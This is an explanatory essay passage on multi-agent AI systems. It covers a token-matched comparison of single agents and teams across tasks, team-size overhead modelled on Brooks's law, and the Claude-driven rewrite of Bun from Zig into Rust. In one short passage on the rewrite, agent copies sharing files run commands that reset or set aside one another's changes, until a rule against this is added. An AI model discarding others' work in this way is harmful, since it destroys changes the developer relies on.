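In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents and teams more fairly by giving both the same total number of tokens. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks.

There were four types of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent handed out work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated each other. The fourth combined a lead agent with some direct discussion between agents. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that the agents completed.

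| Task | Single agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Searching the web | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| Office work | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| Using a command line | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

Across all tasks and team types, working in a team made almost no difference on average (−0.3%). Teams sometimes did much better or much worse, depending mostly on the task.

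A financial question is easy to divide among agents. One can read news about regulation, a second can read a company's official filings and a third can study its operations, while a lead agent combines the findings. Each needs little from the others until then. Teams with a lead agent scored 80.8% higher, in relative terms, than single agents. Because the teams had no more tokens than the single agents, this result is better evidence than Anthropic's that dividing work helps.

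In Minecraft, players make objects by placing materials in a grid. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps. It looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and made the wall. A team of three split up the work, with one agent looking up the recipe, another checking which materials were available and the third making the wall. Only the third agent was needed, because looking up the recipe was quick and every agent could already see the materials. The team used up its tokens on messages about the task.

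Communication also made the agents' turns shorter. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with a lead agent took 27.7, and a team that also held discussions took 44.3. All had about 4,800 tokens per task, so the average turn shrank from about 670 tokens for the single agent to about 110 for the team that held discussions, which left very little room to reason.

The same figures limit how far the result applies. Agents now work on some tasks for hours and use millions of tokens. Coordination overhead that ruins a 4,800-token task might hardly matter on these longer tasks, though they also give agents more to coordinate.

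Teams that just joined their agents' answers did worst overall, completing 37.0% of tasks compared with 46.6% for single agents. Each agent had only a share of the tokens, and nothing compared their answers. As with repeated attempts, more answers don't help unless something can pick out the good ones.

Kim and colleagues found that teams rarely help when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and this finding held up best in their statistical checks. It makes the contrast between finance and Minecraft harder to interpret, because single agents scored below that threshold in finance and above it in Minecraft. But they also scored above it in office work, where most types of team made little difference. A high single-agent score therefore can't be the whole reason that teams did so badly at planning in Minecraft, and the order of the steps probably matters too.

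Several lines of thought can work better than one even when they use the same total amount of computation, but they can do much worse on tasks whose steps depend on one another.

### How many agents are too many?

In 1975 the software engineer Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, and the number of pairs who may have to talk grows faster than the number of people. Doubling a team from 8 people to 16 raises the number of pairs from 28 to 120.

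*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for a similar effect among AI agents that build applications. As the number of agents grew, each agent used fewer tokens until there were about eight agents, and then more. The team's total token use kept rising.

To see how this can happen, suppose the agents equally share a project that takes 640,000 tokens of work, and each agent also uses 10,000 tokens to communicate with each of the others.

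| Agents | Work per agent | Communication per agent | Total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640,000 | 0 | 640,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 30,000 | 190,000 |
| 8 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 150,000 |
| 16 | 40,000 | 150,000 | 190,000 |

If all the agents write at the same speed, a team of eight finishes first. A team of sixteen takes as long as a team of four and uses four times as many tokens. The best team size depends on how much communication each pair of agents needs. If each pair needed only a hundredth as much, the best size would be 80. The study's figure of eight therefore applies to certain tasks and a certain way of working, and tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the applications.

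Kim and colleagues also found that the best number of agents varied when they tried teams of up to nine on web research. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when the agents debated. They suggest that sharing internal states might reduce communication overhead, but they didn't test this.

Much larger groups of agents can work well if the agents hardly need to communicate. They can then follow the same written rules and rely on an automatic test to find mistakes.

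### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how copies of Claude translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that wasn't yet available to the public.

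The project went through several stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Copies of Claude worked out how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory, because Rust requires this information.
3. Claude translated three files as a trial.
4. Four groups of 16 copies translated the program's 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two looked for mistakes and another made corrections.
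5. More copies fixed the errors that prevented the program from running, and then worked until it passed its tests.

At first, the copies interfered with one another. They shared one set of files, and within about two minutes, some ran commands that set aside or reset others' changes. Sumner had Claude add a rule against these commands to every copy's instructions. Altogether, he used about 50 automated workflows, each of which repeated a cycle of work, review and correction.

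The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days. If all 64 copies worked throughout, a single copy would have needed about four months, so running copies in parallel was essential for finishing the rewrite in 11 days. But even if thousands of copies had translated the program instantly, the other stages would still have taken about nine days, as Amdahl's law predicts.

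The task suited parallel work extremely well. The original program already specified what every file had to do, so the copies didn't have to agree on a design. Bun also had a test suite with about a million checks. The tests were written in a separate language, so they worked whether Bun used Zig or Rust. Most new software projects have neither advantage.

Sumner said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used the new version of Bun since June and that hardly anyone had noticed. Simon Willison (2026), an outside programmer, examined his own copy and found a version of Bun newer than any official release. This supports Sumner's account but doesn't show that the translation is free of mistakes.

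Sumner showed the copies that looked for mistakes only the new code, withheld the reasoning of the copy that had written it, and told them to assume the code was wrong. One found that the new code released a piece of memory too early, so another part of the program would use that memory after it was gone and then try to release it again. The code had looked plausible and had passed Rust's own checks.

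This is a reason to doubt that the threads of one mind should always share everything. A thread that has read the argument for a piece of work may find it harder to spot flaws in the work. Similarly, judges in the hidden-profile experiments interpreted new facts in favour of the option they already preferred. A mind with many threads might do better if some of them formed their own opinions before learning what the others thought.

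The Bun project shows a large practical difference for this type of task, but it doesn't show a difference in principle, because programmers could have done the same translation file by file. It also doesn't show a difference in understanding. Reading a million lines of new code at one line every two seconds would take a person about 70 eight-hour days, so Sumner relied mainly on the tests and the reviewing copies. But the copies worked on one file or one group of errors at a time, and none of them had to understand the whole program either.
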